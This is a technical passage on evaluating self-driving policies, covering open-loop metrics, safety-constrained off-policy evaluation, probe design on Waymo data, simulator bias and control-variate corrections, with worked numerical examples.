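They tested this on 82 variants of one driving model in CARLA, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The closed-loop measure was CARLA's *Driving Score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The uncertainty-weighted error correlated at 0.69 with this score, about 0.08 higher than the best existing measure. The advantage may be slightly overstated, because the new measure combines several errors using tuned weights, and tuning them on the same 82 variants would inflate the correlation.

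The left, straight or right measure had a correlation of only 0.22 here, compared with 0.65 in 2018. The four-second *NAVSIM* score also had a weaker correlation than it had in nuPlan. A correlation found with one set of policies and tests therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. In another trial, with a remote-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, the uncertainty-weighted error was the best predictor of success rate, but the unweighted error predicted the Driving Score better.

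### When a score can rank policies

A correlation is easier to judge as the chance of putting two randomly chosen policies in the right order. If both scores follow a normal distribution and r is their correlation, this chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The last column of the table uses this formula, so it is only approximate.

| Score on recordings | Closed-loop test | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
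|---|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error (Codevilla and colleagues) | CARLA, success rate | 0.39 | 63% |
| The same, with side cameras | CARLA, success rate | 0.77 | 78% |
| Left, straight or right (Aich and colleagues) | CARLA, Driving Score | 0.22 | 57% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error (Aich and colleagues) | CARLA, Driving Score | 0.69 | 74% |
| Single-stage test (Cao and colleagues) | nuPlan | 0.83 | 81% |
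| Pseudo-simulation (Cao and colleagues) | nuPlan | 0.89 | 85% |

These percentages apply to policies as varied as those in each study, some of which were very poor. Cao and colleagues included ten that simply held a constant speed or acceleration. A developer usually compares two similar releases. With a correlation of 0.89, a policy that scores one standard deviation higher than another on recordings drives better in the closed-loop test about 92% of the time. If it scores only a tenth of a standard deviation higher, the probability falls to 55%, close to chance.

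That calculation treats the two policies as unrelated, but open-loop error may be more closely linked to closed-loop performance when the models share a design. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as models of one design were trained with more computing power. More training data may not have the same effect. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), open-loop error kept falling as the training set grew, but closed-loop driving did not improve indefinitely.

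A score may also rank policies well for reasons that have little to do with safety. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight methods on the *NAVSIM* benchmark and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90, and 25 of the 28 pairs of methods were in the same order on both. But with only eight methods, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.98. The part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop result, while the part that measures collisions had a correlation of only 0.45.

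SafeDrive had the best collision score but came third on *NAVSIM* and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say the version of Bench2Drive used for these results reports slow driving separately, so the cause is unclear.

Open-loop scores are therefore most useful for discarding clearly worse policies before running compute-intensive simulations. For stronger claims, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one score from real recordings with a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

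### Why a ranking is weaker than a crash rate

Even a perfect ranking of two policies wouldn't show whether the top policy is safer by 5% or by a factor of ten, or whether either is safe enough to carry passengers.

The collision figures inside the *NAVSIM* score can't serve as a crash rate. SafeDrive's collision score of 99.5% means that at least one four-second scene in 200 ended in a collision for which it was at fault. Treated as a rate, that would be at least one crash every 13 minutes. But the scenes are much harder than ordinary driving, and the benchmark has no weights to correct for this. Weights couldn't fully correct it anyway, because the filter removes easy scenes altogether, and a policy that crashes in one of them violates the support condition.

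The benchmark is also far too small to measure a low crash rate. Its 12,000 test scenes contain about 13 hours of driving, or roughly 270 miles at 20 miles per hour. If those scenes were ordinary driving and a policy avoided every collision, the 3/n rule would show only that it crashes less than once every 90 miles.

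## Collecting more test data without adding danger

If a target policy swerves where the recorded drivers nearly always braked, a longer log of the same drivers adds little, and the tester needs new data that includes swerving. The tester can choose how the data-collecting car drives, and the most precise estimate often comes from driving that differs from both the recorded drivers' behaviour and the target policy's. But the actions that reveal most about crashes tend to cause them, so choosing actions for precision alone can make the test more dangerous than the driving it is meant to assess.

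### The most informative way to drive

*Logging-policy design* means choosing the behaviour policy before collecting the data. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study it for recommender systems, such as the software that picks a playlist for a streaming service's home page. If the outcome is a yes or no and the tester knows its probability r(s, a) for each action, the most precise weighted estimate comes from choosing actions in proportion to

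π(a | s) √r(s, a)

This is the same square-root rule as for scenarios with random outcomes. If one log must be used to evaluate several candidate policies, averaging the variance over the candidates gives the same rule, with the root mean square of their action probabilities in place of π.

In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from a well-chosen logging policy gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations from one that picked at random. Douglas and colleagues also show that the optimal logging policy earns more reward than the target policy while it collects the data, because it favours items that people like. In driving, where the outcome being estimated is a crash, the same rule makes the car crash more often.

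### A limit on expected cost

*Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) adds a safety limit to the search for a precise estimate. It models the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step, the car in state s takes an action a, and the next state depends only on s, a and chance. The action brings a reward r(s, a), which is whatever the tester wants to measure, and a cost c(s, a) of zero or more, which is the harm done while measuring it.

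For a single decision, their method chooses the behaviour policy b that minimises

E_b[ (π/b)² r² ]

subject to the limit

E_b[c] ≤ (1 + ε) E_π[c]

The first expression is the part of the variance that depends on b. The number ε is the extra danger the tester accepts, as a fraction of the target policy's expected cost. When ε = 0, the expected cost of collecting the data must not exceed that of running the target policy.

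This problem always has a solution, because the target policy meets the limit. The best b therefore gives an estimate at least as precise as running the target policy would. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best b without getting stuck at a local optimum. The estimate is unbiased because the search includes only policies that meet the support condition. Under this condition, b may leave out an action only if the target policy never takes it or the action's reward is zero.

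Suppose there are two actions. The target policy takes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. The first has a return of 1 and no cost, and the second has a return of 10 and a cost of 1. The average return is 1.9. If the behaviour policy takes the second action with probability m, the variance of one weighted run is

0.81/(1 − m) + 1/m − 3.61

The expected cost is m, so a limit on it is a limit on m. The table's last column multiplies the variance by the cost per run, which gives the total cost of reaching a fixed accuracy.

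| Limit on expected cost | Share of second action | Variance | Total cost for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as target policy (ε = 0) | 10% | 7.29 | 100% |
| Twice as high (ε = 1) | 20% | 2.40 | 66% |
| Three times as high (ε = 2) | 30% | 0.88 | 36% |
| None | 53% | 0 | one run is enough |

Without a limit on cost, either action gives a weighted return of exactly 1.9, so one run is enough, at 5.3 times the usual cost. If no extra cost is allowed, there is no gain. A higher cost per run can still reduce the total cost, because the tester needs fewer runs.

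The result depends on which action carries the cost. If the first action had the cost of 1 and the second had none, the zero-variance policy's average cost per run would be 0.47 instead of 0.9, and even the strictest limit would allow it.

### Several decisions, learned from old logs

For a longer drive, the method works backwards from the last step. At each step it solves the single-decision problem again, with r² replaced by a quantity r̃ that includes the uncertainty still to come. At the last step r̃ is r². Before that it is

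r̃ₜ(s, a) = 2 Q(s, a) r(s, a) − r(s, a)² + E[ (π/b) r̃ₜ₊₁(s′, a′) ]

where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a and then following the target policy, s′ is the next state, and the target policy chooses a′. The ratio π/b is that of the next action, whose behaviour policy the method has already found.

At every step, whatever state the car is in, the expected remaining cost may not exceed (1 + ε) times what it would be under the target policy from that state. This is stricter than a limit on the whole drive, which would allow reckless driving at a junction if the rest of the drive were safe enough to offset it.

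The tester can learn Q, r̃ and the expected costs from old logs with fitted Q evaluation. The logs need only contain separate steps, each with its state, action, reward, cost and next state, and the tester doesn't have to know which policy was driving. The tester then uses the new data in a per-decision weighted estimate. Errors in the learned quantities make that estimate less precise but don't bias it, unless they cause the method to drop an action whose reward was wrongly estimated as zero.

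Errors in the learned costs are more serious, because they undermine the safety limit. In the earlier cut-in example, the log could easily have contained no crashes from swerving. Swerving would then have a learned cost of zero, and a car that always swerved would seem to meet the strictest limit. If 0.5% of swerves actually end in a crash, that car would crash nearly twice as often as the target policy. Chen, Liu and Zhang acknowledge that a very small log may produce an inaccurate behaviour policy, and in that case they recommend running the target policy instead.

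### Results on grids and simulated robots

The experiments all used ε = 0 and covered two grid worlds and five simulated robots. In each, the researchers evaluated 30 target policies 30 times and gave every method the same log of 1,000 episodes. The table compares their method with an earlier one by Liu and Zhang that minimises variance without a cost limit. All figures are relative to running the target policy.

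| Test | Cost per run, with limit | Cost per run, no limit | Total cost for the same accuracy, with limit | Total cost for the same accuracy, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1,000 states | 86% | 160% | 47% | 74% |
| Grid, 27,000 states | 85% | 159% | 49% | 77% |
| Ant | 90% | 140% | 75% | 114% |
| Hopper | 93% | 152% | 55% | 82% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 88% | 140% | 68% | 101% |
| Inverted pendulum | 96% | 174% | 43% | 62% |
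| Walker | 95% | 149% | 69% | 103% |

The limited method had a lower cost in every test. On the robots, its variance was 16% to 56% lower than that of running the target policy. The unlimited method was slightly more precise per run, but its extra cost outweighed that gain in three of the five robot tests. For the grids, the paper's main text gives a saving of 57.5%, but its appendix gives 51% to 53%. The table uses the appendix figures.

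These gains at ε = 0 were possible because the informative actions were often low-cost, as in the example with the costs swapped. The grids had random rewards and costs. For the robots, the cost was the size of the control signals, because sudden movements can be unsafe. None of the tests involved driving or rare accidents.

A behaviour policy can also lose its advantage when it moves from a simulator to the real system. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, address this by training the policy against an adversary that alters the simulator's dynamics to maximise the variance. An optional penalty keeps the altered dynamics close to the original. They report that the resulting policy is less sensitive to such changes. However, their objective sets no limit on danger, and an inaccurate simulator can make estimates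 of danger wrong as easily as estimates of variance.

### When the measured event is the harm

For a crash rate, the reward and the cost are the same thing. Let y be 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and let C be the probability of a crash per run while the data are being collected. For any behaviour policy that gives an unbiased weighted estimate, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_b[w² y] ≥ μ² / C

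The relative standard error after n runs is therefore at least

√( (1 − C) / (nC) )

Here nC is the expected number of crashes during the test. Unless a large share of the runs crash, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, however the car drives. A limit of (1 + ε) on the cost also limits the reduction in variance to a factor of about 1 + ε, and with ε = 0 the variance can't fall at all.

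In the cut-in example, suppose swerving leads to a crash 0.5% of the time and braking 0.02%, and the target policy chooses each half the time. Estimating the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% by running the target policy takes about 38,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The square-root rule has the car swerve in 83% of cut-ins, which reduces the number of cut-ins needed to about 27,000 but raises the number of crashes to about 111.

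Accelerated sampling in a simulator has the same requirement, but simulated crashes harm nobody. On a road, a cost limit is more useful when the tester is measuring something milder than crashes, such as how often the car brakes hard. Some informative actions may then be harmless, but the test estimates the rate of hard braking rather than the crash rate.

### A known safe baseline

Chen, Liu and Zhang set their limit relative to the target policy, which is awkward if the target policy is new software that may be dangerous. *SaVeR*, short for Safe Variance Reduction, uses a different yardstick. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, assume that the tester already has a safe baseline policy and knows its average safety score, V₀, where a higher score is safer. After every episode k, the expected scores of the policies used so far must satisfy

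V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₖ ≥ (1 − α) k V₀

with high probability. The number α is the shortfall that the tester tolerates.

SaVeR tracks a safety budget, the left-hand side minus the right, less a margin for uncertainty in the estimated scores. When the budget is negative, SaVeR runs the baseline. Otherwise, it explores during the first √K of K planned episodes and then favours actions that the target policy takes often and whose outcomes vary most. Suppose the baseline scores 1, a risky trip scores 0 and α is 0.1. Each baseline trip adds 0.1 to the budget and each risky trip subtracts 0.9, so the car can make one risky trip for every nine baseline trips.

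As printed, the rule checks only the budget left by earlier episodes. That budget starts at zero, so the first episode explores, and a risky episode can push the total below the limit before the baseline restores it. A road tester would want to set aside enough budget before each risky trip.

For some problems, no method can be both safe and efficient. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this with an example of three actions, where the least safe action also has by far the most variable outcome. A precise estimate requires taking that action often, which would break the safety limit. In problems without this conflict, SaVeR's error approaches that of a method that knows all the variances in advance. SaVeR was also more accurate than simply running the target policy while the budget was positive and the baseline otherwise.

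Those experiments had at most 30 actions in a single state, or 16 states in a grid. Traffic meets none of the theory's assumptions, which are a finite list of states, known probabilities of moving between them and, for the main guarantees, only one route to each state.

The form of the limit is also poorly suited to driving. Suppose the score is 1 for a trip without a crash and 0 for a trip with one, and the baseline crashes once in a million trips. With α at 1%, the limit allows about one crash in 100 trips, which is 10,000 times the baseline rate. To let the crash rate no more than double, α would have to be about one in a million. SaVeR's margin for uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state and action, so reducing it that far would take more than ten trillion visits.

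### Sending probes where the logs are thin

A tester who already has a log doesn't need to collect all the data again. Li and colleagues' method, Flow-Constrained Audit Design (CAD), adds a small number of *probes*, which are extra drives under a policy chosen to fill the gaps in the log.

If probes make up a share f of all the drives, the combined data visit state s and take action a with frequency

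q(s, a) = (1 − f) d_b(s, a) + f d_probe(s, a)

where d_b and d_probe are the visit shares in the log and the probes. CAD chooses the probes to minimise

Ψ = Σ d_π(s, a)² / q(s, a)

Ψ is the average squared importance weight. Its minimum is 1, reached when the combined data match the target policy's visits exactly, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero somewhere the target policy goes. Dividing the amount of data by Ψ gives the effective sample size.

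For the cut-in log, the best probes swerve more often than the target policy does. Adding 1,000 cut-ins in which the car swerves half the time, as the target policy would, raises the effective sample size from 784 to about 2,600. If the car swerves in all 1,000, the effective sample size rises to about 4,300. At the crash rates above, swerving in all 1,000 would cause about five crashes, compared with 2.6 under the target policy and 0.2 if the car always braked.

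In a longer drive, a car can't simply appear in the state that the tester wants to observe. CAD therefore considers only visit shares that satisfy the balance between arrivals and departures used in marginal importance sampling. It proceeds in rounds:

1. From all the data so far, estimate how each action changes the state, and from that how often the target policy would visit each state and take each action.
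2. Find the visit shares for the next probes that minimise Ψ, and convert them into a policy.
3. Drive some of the probes with this policy and add them to the data.
4. After the last round, estimate the visit shares again and calculate the marginal importance sampling estimate from the log and probes together.

Li and colleagues used three rounds. More rounds allow more corrections, but leave fewer probes in each from which to learn.

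In a small grid, the log's driver rarely reached the area that the target policy used. With 100 logged episodes, the mean squared error was 8.8 from the log alone, 0.74 after adding five runs of the target policy, and 0.085 after adding five CAD probes instead. With 200 probes, both methods were accurate and differed little. In a simulated moon landing with 2,000 logged episodes and 200 probes, the true value was about 14, and the typical error was 2.5 with CAD and 7.6 with runs of the target policy.

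### An audit on Waymo data

The driving test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose scenarios each contain about nine seconds of recorded traffic. The behaviour policy was the recorded human driver, with acceleration and steering reconstructed from the car's movement. The target policy was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues ran both in Waymax, a driving simulator, on scenarios the target policy had not been trained on.

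To make the problem manageable, they described each state with 12 numbers, such as motion relative to nearby traffic, then grouped the states into 40 overlapping clusters and the actions into 25 groups. In each round, they trained five neural networks to predict how the car's state changes, and used each network to simulate 200 drives to estimate which states the car would reach under the target policy.

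The score was a penalty for each step in which the car left the road or overlapped another object. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated total score over 50 repetitions, multiplied by 100. The random probes followed the human driver 80% of the time and otherwise chose a control at random.

| Logged drives | Probes | Log alone | Random probes | Target policy as probe | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
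| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.83 | 2.85 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

With 1,000 logged drives, 50 CAD probes gave a smaller error than 200 runs of the target policy. Doubling the log to 2,000 drives barely helped on its own, because the extra drives showed the same kind of human behaviour. The diverging per-decision and doubly robust estimates had errors above 1,000 on the table's scale.

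CAD's advantage disappeared when probes were plentiful compared with the log. It did about as well as the target policy at 200 probes and slightly worse with 500 logged drives, although both differences could be due to chance. Its error also rose from 1.13 to 1.43 when probes increased from 50 to 100. This may also be chance, or bias from the clusters and learned models, which more probes don't necessarily remove. The comparison also omits the simplest alternative, ignoring the log and averaging the penalties from the target policy's own runs.

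The score gives little weight to crashes more than a few seconds ahead. Each step lasts a tenth of a second and counts for 10% less than the one before, so about 90% of the total weight falls in the first 2.2 seconds. Overlapping another car for one step after five seconds counts only about 0.5% as much as it would at the start. The audit therefore shows that well-chosen probes can fill gaps in a driving log, but not that they can measure a crash rate.

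Li and colleagues call this a real-world case study, which is true of the logs but not of the probes. The probes ran in Waymax, so the errors measure agreement with a simulated result, and how well that carries over to a road depends on Waymax's realism. CAD sets no limit on how dangerous its probes may be. In a simulator it doesn't need one. For a real car, a tester could add the condition

Σ d_probe(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ L

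where L is the highest acceptable expected cost. The condition is linear in the visit shares, so the problem would stay convex. The tester would still need to know the costs in exactly the situations where the log is thin.

### Whether a cost limit makes a road test safe

An expected cost depends on how the tester scores different harms. If a scrape counts as 1 and a death as 100, a behaviour policy that replaces 100 scrapes with one death has the same expected cost. The average also doesn't reflect who is hurt. A car could protect its passenger by shifting risk to cyclists, who never agreed to take part in the test, and still stay within the limit on expected cost.

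The limit is also an average over chance outcomes, so it permits a very dangerous action if the car takes it rarely enough. That is hard to defend when the tester has deliberately added the action to learn from it. A stricter rule would cap the risk of each action and let the car choose at random only among actions below the cap. The car might vary which lane it uses or how early it slows down, but never swerve without a clear lane beside it. The data would then support fewer conclusions, because some of the target policy's actions would remain unobserved.

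Chen, Liu and Zhang prefer a relative limit partly because a fixed one may be impossible to meet. On a public road, that seems a reason for a fixed limit, because the test shouldn't take place there if no behaviour policy can collect the data at an acceptable risk.

Even a suitable limit is hard to keep to while a system is still learning. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that methods that learn from stored data struggle to stay within safety limits during data collection, because exploration can lead them into risky areas. The paper is about training policies, but evaluating them involves the same difficulty, since the method has to judge the danger of actions it has hardly tried.

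### Simulation, closed tracks and safety drivers

In a simulator, the tester can drop the safety constraint and choose the most informative behaviour, but the results are subject to simulator bias. It makes sense to search for dangerous situations in simulation first, then use the limited number of real drives to check whether the simulator models those situations accurately.

Testing on a closed track uses the real car, including its brakes and tyres, without endangering the public. Feng and colleagues also added simulated traffic, so their Lincoln could collide with simulated vehicles without damage. But a track test includes only the situations that the tester stages. It can measure how often the car fails in each situation, and estimating a crash rate also requires data from ordinary traffic on how often each situation occurs.

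A safety driver makes a test on public roads less dangerous, but also prevents most of the crashes that the tester wants to count. Suppose the safety driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. If the tester knew this figure exactly, and if the driver's failures were random, each remaining crash could count as 100, but a relative standard error of 10% would still take 100 actual crashes. The crashes that a safety driver fails to prevent are also probably the most sudden, so they don't represent the other 99. Simulating what would have happened without each takeover avoids the need for actual crashes, but brings back simulator bias.

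## What the estimate assumes about the simulator

Once a scenario has begun, the simulator decides what the policy sees, how the car moves and what everyone else does. Errors in any of these cause simulator bias, the gap between the simulated crash rate μ_sim and the real rate μ_real. The expected squared error of a simulated estimate is

E[(μ̂ − μ_real)²] = (μ_sim − μ_real)² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of a single weighted run and n is the number of runs. More runs and better sampling reduce only the second term. If a policy really crashes in 10 of every million scenarios, but in 7 of every million in simulation, more runs only narrow the interval around 7.

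When developers compare two releases in the same simulator, the bias cancels if the simulator gets both crash rates wrong by the same factor. But releases can crash in different ways, and the simulator may reproduce some types of crash better than others. Suppose it reproduces all rear-end crashes but only half of junction crashes. Per million scenarios, release A has 6 rear-end and 4 junction crashes, and release B has 1 rear-end and 10 junction crashes. B is 10% more dangerous, with 11 crashes against A's 10, but it looks 25% safer in simulation, with 6 crashes against A's 8.

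### Small errors in the physics

Small errors in the simulator can cause large errors in the estimated rate of a rare event. In the earlier braking example, the policy crashed when the severity of the braking ahead exceeded 4, which happened 3.17 times in 100,000. If the simulated brakes were slightly too good, so that a crash required a severity of 4.2, the estimated rate would fall to 1.33 in 100,000. A 5% error in the threshold would thus make the estimate 58% too low. For a more common event with a threshold of 1, the same 5% error would lower the estimate by only 7%. A simulator accurate enough to estimate how often hard braking occurs may therefore still give a poor estimate of the crash rate.

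Inaccurate vehicle dynamics can cause this kind of error. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) needs 14.1 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², and 16.1 metres at 7 m/s². If the policy starts braking 15 metres from a stopped lorry, a car simulated at 8 m/s² stops with 0.9 metres to spare, but a real car whose slightly worse tyres limit it to 7 m/s² hits the lorry at nearly 4 metres per second.

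Software timing matters just as much. Some simulators pause the world while the driving software works out its next action, which leaves out the distance a real car would travel in that time. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance at this speed, so the car hits the lorry at 3 metres per second even with the stronger brakes.

A simulator usually registers a crash when two outlines overlap, so estimating injuries requires a separate formula that converts the impact speed and direction into a probability of injury. If that probability is 30% too low for every crash, the estimated injury rate will also be 30% too low, however many runs the tester does. A simulator that stops at the first contact also misses whatever follows. It would have recorded the fatal Phoenix motorcycle crash as a rear-end collision and left out the second car that hit the rider.

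### Simulated camera images

Simulators that give the policy the exact positions of other road users leave out perception failures, such as the sun-glare crashes that Norden and colleagues found with OpenPilot. O'Kelly and colleagues used a video-game engine to render camera images and supply lidar data so they could test the whole driving system. Rendered images can still differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network.

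Newer simulators build their images from recordings. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes two from Comma AI, one of which, the reprojective simulator, shifts recorded images. It treats the scene as static, gets reflections and headlights wrong at night, and typically works only within about four metres of the recorded position. Its visual flaws grow as the car moves away from the recorded path, and policies learned to use these flaws to decide what to do next. Such a policy could recover from a drift in simulation but fail to do so on a road, where the flaws are absent.

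Comma AI tested the world model by commanding a sideways movement of half a metre and measuring the movement in the generated images. Over 1,500 runs, the images showed less movement than commanded. A test in this simulator would therefore understate how far a policy drifts.

The world model also receives one second of images and positions from later in the recording, and it generates images that lead towards them. This is useful for teaching a policy to recover, which is the model's intended purpose, but it would be a serious fault in a simulator used to estimate crash rates. Nearly all recorded drives end safely, so simulated drives would tend to end safely too.

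### How other road users react

The largest uncertainty is probably how other people would have responded to the policy. The simplest way to simulate them is *log replay*, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. If the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind drives into it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) notes that replay makes other drivers seem far too aggressive, because nothing can make them deviate from their route.

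*Rule-based agents* follow formulas for keeping a safe distance and changing lanes. Montali and colleagues consider them too accommodating. Suppose the policy cuts in 10 metres ahead of a car that is closing at 8 metres per second. An agent that brakes immediately at 6 m/s² needs 5.3 metres to match the policy's speed. A person who takes a second to react travels 8 metres closer before braking, so they need 13.3 metres and crash. A policy that cuts in like this would look safe among rule-based agents.

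*Learned agents* imitate recorded road users, usually with a neural network. They can react in more varied ways, but their training data limit how well they do so. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their motorway recordings contain no information about how people interact with automated cars.

| Other road users | How they can create a crash | How they can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | The car behind doesn't slow down when the policy brakes earlier than the recorded driver | A car that gave way to the recorded driver also gives way to the policy, even if the policy arrives later |
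| Rule-based | A car keeps to its lane and hits something that a person would steer around | Every driver notices a dangerous manoeuvre at once |
| Learned | Small errors build up until cars drift into each other | The training data contain few distracted drivers, so the simulation does too |

Human reviewers can remove some false crashes, as they do at Waymo, but they can't identify crashes the simulator misses, because there is no event for them to review.

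Accelerated sampling relies on these models where they are weakest, because it is designed to produce close cut-ins and sudden braking, for which there are few recordings. The importance weight corrects for how often such situations arise, but not for unrealistic reactions to them.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known public test of simulated road users is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. Its 44,920 test scenarios come from Waymo's recordings, and the scoring works as follows:

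1. The entrant's model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement.
2. It generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users.
3. For each of nine measures, the organisers make a histogram from the 32 versions and look up the probability it gives to what really happened.
4. They average the nine results, giving double weight to collisions and to leaving the road.

Three of the other measures also concern interaction with other objects or the map: distance to the nearest object, time-to-collision and distance to the road edge. The remaining four describe speed and acceleration, along the road and in turning.

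The table shows some results from 2023. The last row is a copy of the real recording. It doesn't score 1 because the test compares the spread of values over time rather than the values at exact moments.

| Model | Collisions | Distance to nearest object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.287 |
| Best entry (MVTE) | 0.893 | 0.383 | 0.645 |
| Copy of the recording | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.722 |

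A collision score of 0.893 means that about a tenth of the simulated outcomes differed from the recording on whether a road user hit something. Recordings contain very few collisions, so most of these mismatches were probably crashes that happened only in the simulation.

Errors in a low crash rate also barely change the score. Suppose real road users collide in one of every million eight-second scenes, and simulated ones in one of every thousand. In a scene without a collision, the model still gives the right outcome a probability of 0.999. Collisions make up 2/11 of the overall score, so a thousandfold error in the crash rate lowers it by about 0.0002.

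Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge also involves no sensor data, doesn't require models to simulate changing traffic lights, and leaves out road users who appear after the simulation starts. The last omission excludes a child running out from behind a van. Entrants also supply the policy that drives the automated car, so the challenge doesn't test how their simulated road users react to an unfamiliar policy. Some entrants discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove crashes that the automated car caused, which would make it look safer.

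The organisers have since changed the scoring, so results from different years aren't comparable. For example, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 2025 results in which the constant-velocity model scores 0.399. The paper's own model scores 0.715, and most of its remaining gap to the leaders comes from collisions and leaving the road. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), the rule-based simulator SUMO scores 0.653 on the 2024 version, so agents that follow fixed rules can earn much of the available score.

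A model with a higher score can still produce more false crashes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model that imitates human recordings with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitation model had the highest score, 0.755 against 0.725, but a worse collision rate, so a tester who chose it for its score would have more false crashes to remove.

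### Reconstructed crashes and developers' own tests

Another approach starts from real crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These scenarios are realistic in one respect, since each led to a death.

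But the result can't confirm that the simulator is accurate, because it depends on that assumption. Nobody can return to the scene and check whether the software would have stopped in time. Like a log of human driving, the study contains only crashes that humans had.

A more direct check is to run the same test on a track and in the simulator and compare the results. Each test needs several repetitions because real runs vary too. If the closest distance to an obstacle varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 20 runs of each kind can detect an average difference of about 0.3 metres. That difference is harmless when a policy passes three metres from an obstacle, as it usually might, but in the few runs that pass within 0.3 metres it can determine whether the result is a near miss or a crash.

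Recorded drives make this comparison cheaper, because a developer can reconstruct each one in simulation and run the same policy again. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this at NVIDIA in *Sim2Val* with a *neural reconstruction* simulator, which uses neural networks to rebuild a recorded scene and draw it from new viewpoints. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for two measures, the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

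That is encouraging, but it is probably an easy test. The same policy is likely to keep the simulated car near the recorded path, where the images and the other drivers' movements are most reliable. Results for a new release that behaves differently would depend more on the simulator's less reliable output. At junctions, the closest distance also averaged about 10 metres, so most of the drives did not come close to a crash.

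Waymo, NVIDIA and Comma AI each tested their own simulators. The Sim Agents Challenge is more independent because outsiders submit the models and can't see the test recordings. However, it evaluates research models, not the complete simulators that companies use to approve releases. There seems to be no published independent test of whether any of those simulators predicts real crash rates.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

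Pairs of real and simulated runs can also correct an estimate. Let F be the result of a real run, such as the closest distance to another car, and G the simulated result for the same scenario. Suppose the tester has n such pairs and k further scenarios with only a simulated result, G′. Luo and colleagues use the method of *control variates*, in which the estimate of the real average is

(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (β/k) Σ G′ⱼ

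The simulator can be wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as both sets of scenarios come from the distribution of interest. For any β fixed in advance, the two simulated averages then cancel in expectation, leaving the average of F. For example, if the simulated car always keeps 2 metres further away than the real one, that error appears in both averages and cancels. If the developer mostly simulates difficult scenes but drives the real car in ordinary ones, the averages no longer cancel and the estimate is biased.

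The value of β determines the variance. With so many simulated runs that the error in their average is negligible, the variance is

(1/n) [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)]

This is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Substituting that value gives

(1/n) Var(F) (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance, so 100 real runs become as informative as 278. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%. When k is limited, the factor becomes 1 − ρ²k/(k + n).

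In Luo and colleagues' junction data, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations reduced the variance of the average closest distance by 83%. Real driving alone would take 807 runs to match that precision. The reduction ranged from 70% to 83% across both measures, at junctions and on curved roads.

The method was much less effective for a walking robot whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 and reduced the variance by about 6%. They equate the gain with 38% more real tests, but that comparison ignores the 50 real tests used for training. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent to about 6% more tests.

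*Prediction-powered inference* is a closely related method. Its basic form fixes β at 1, so it adds the average difference between real and simulated results to the simulated average. If F and G have the same variance, the variance factor is 2(1 − ρ) instead of 1 − ρ². This factor is 0.40 for a correlation of 0.8, but 1.14 for a correlation of 0.43, in which case the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

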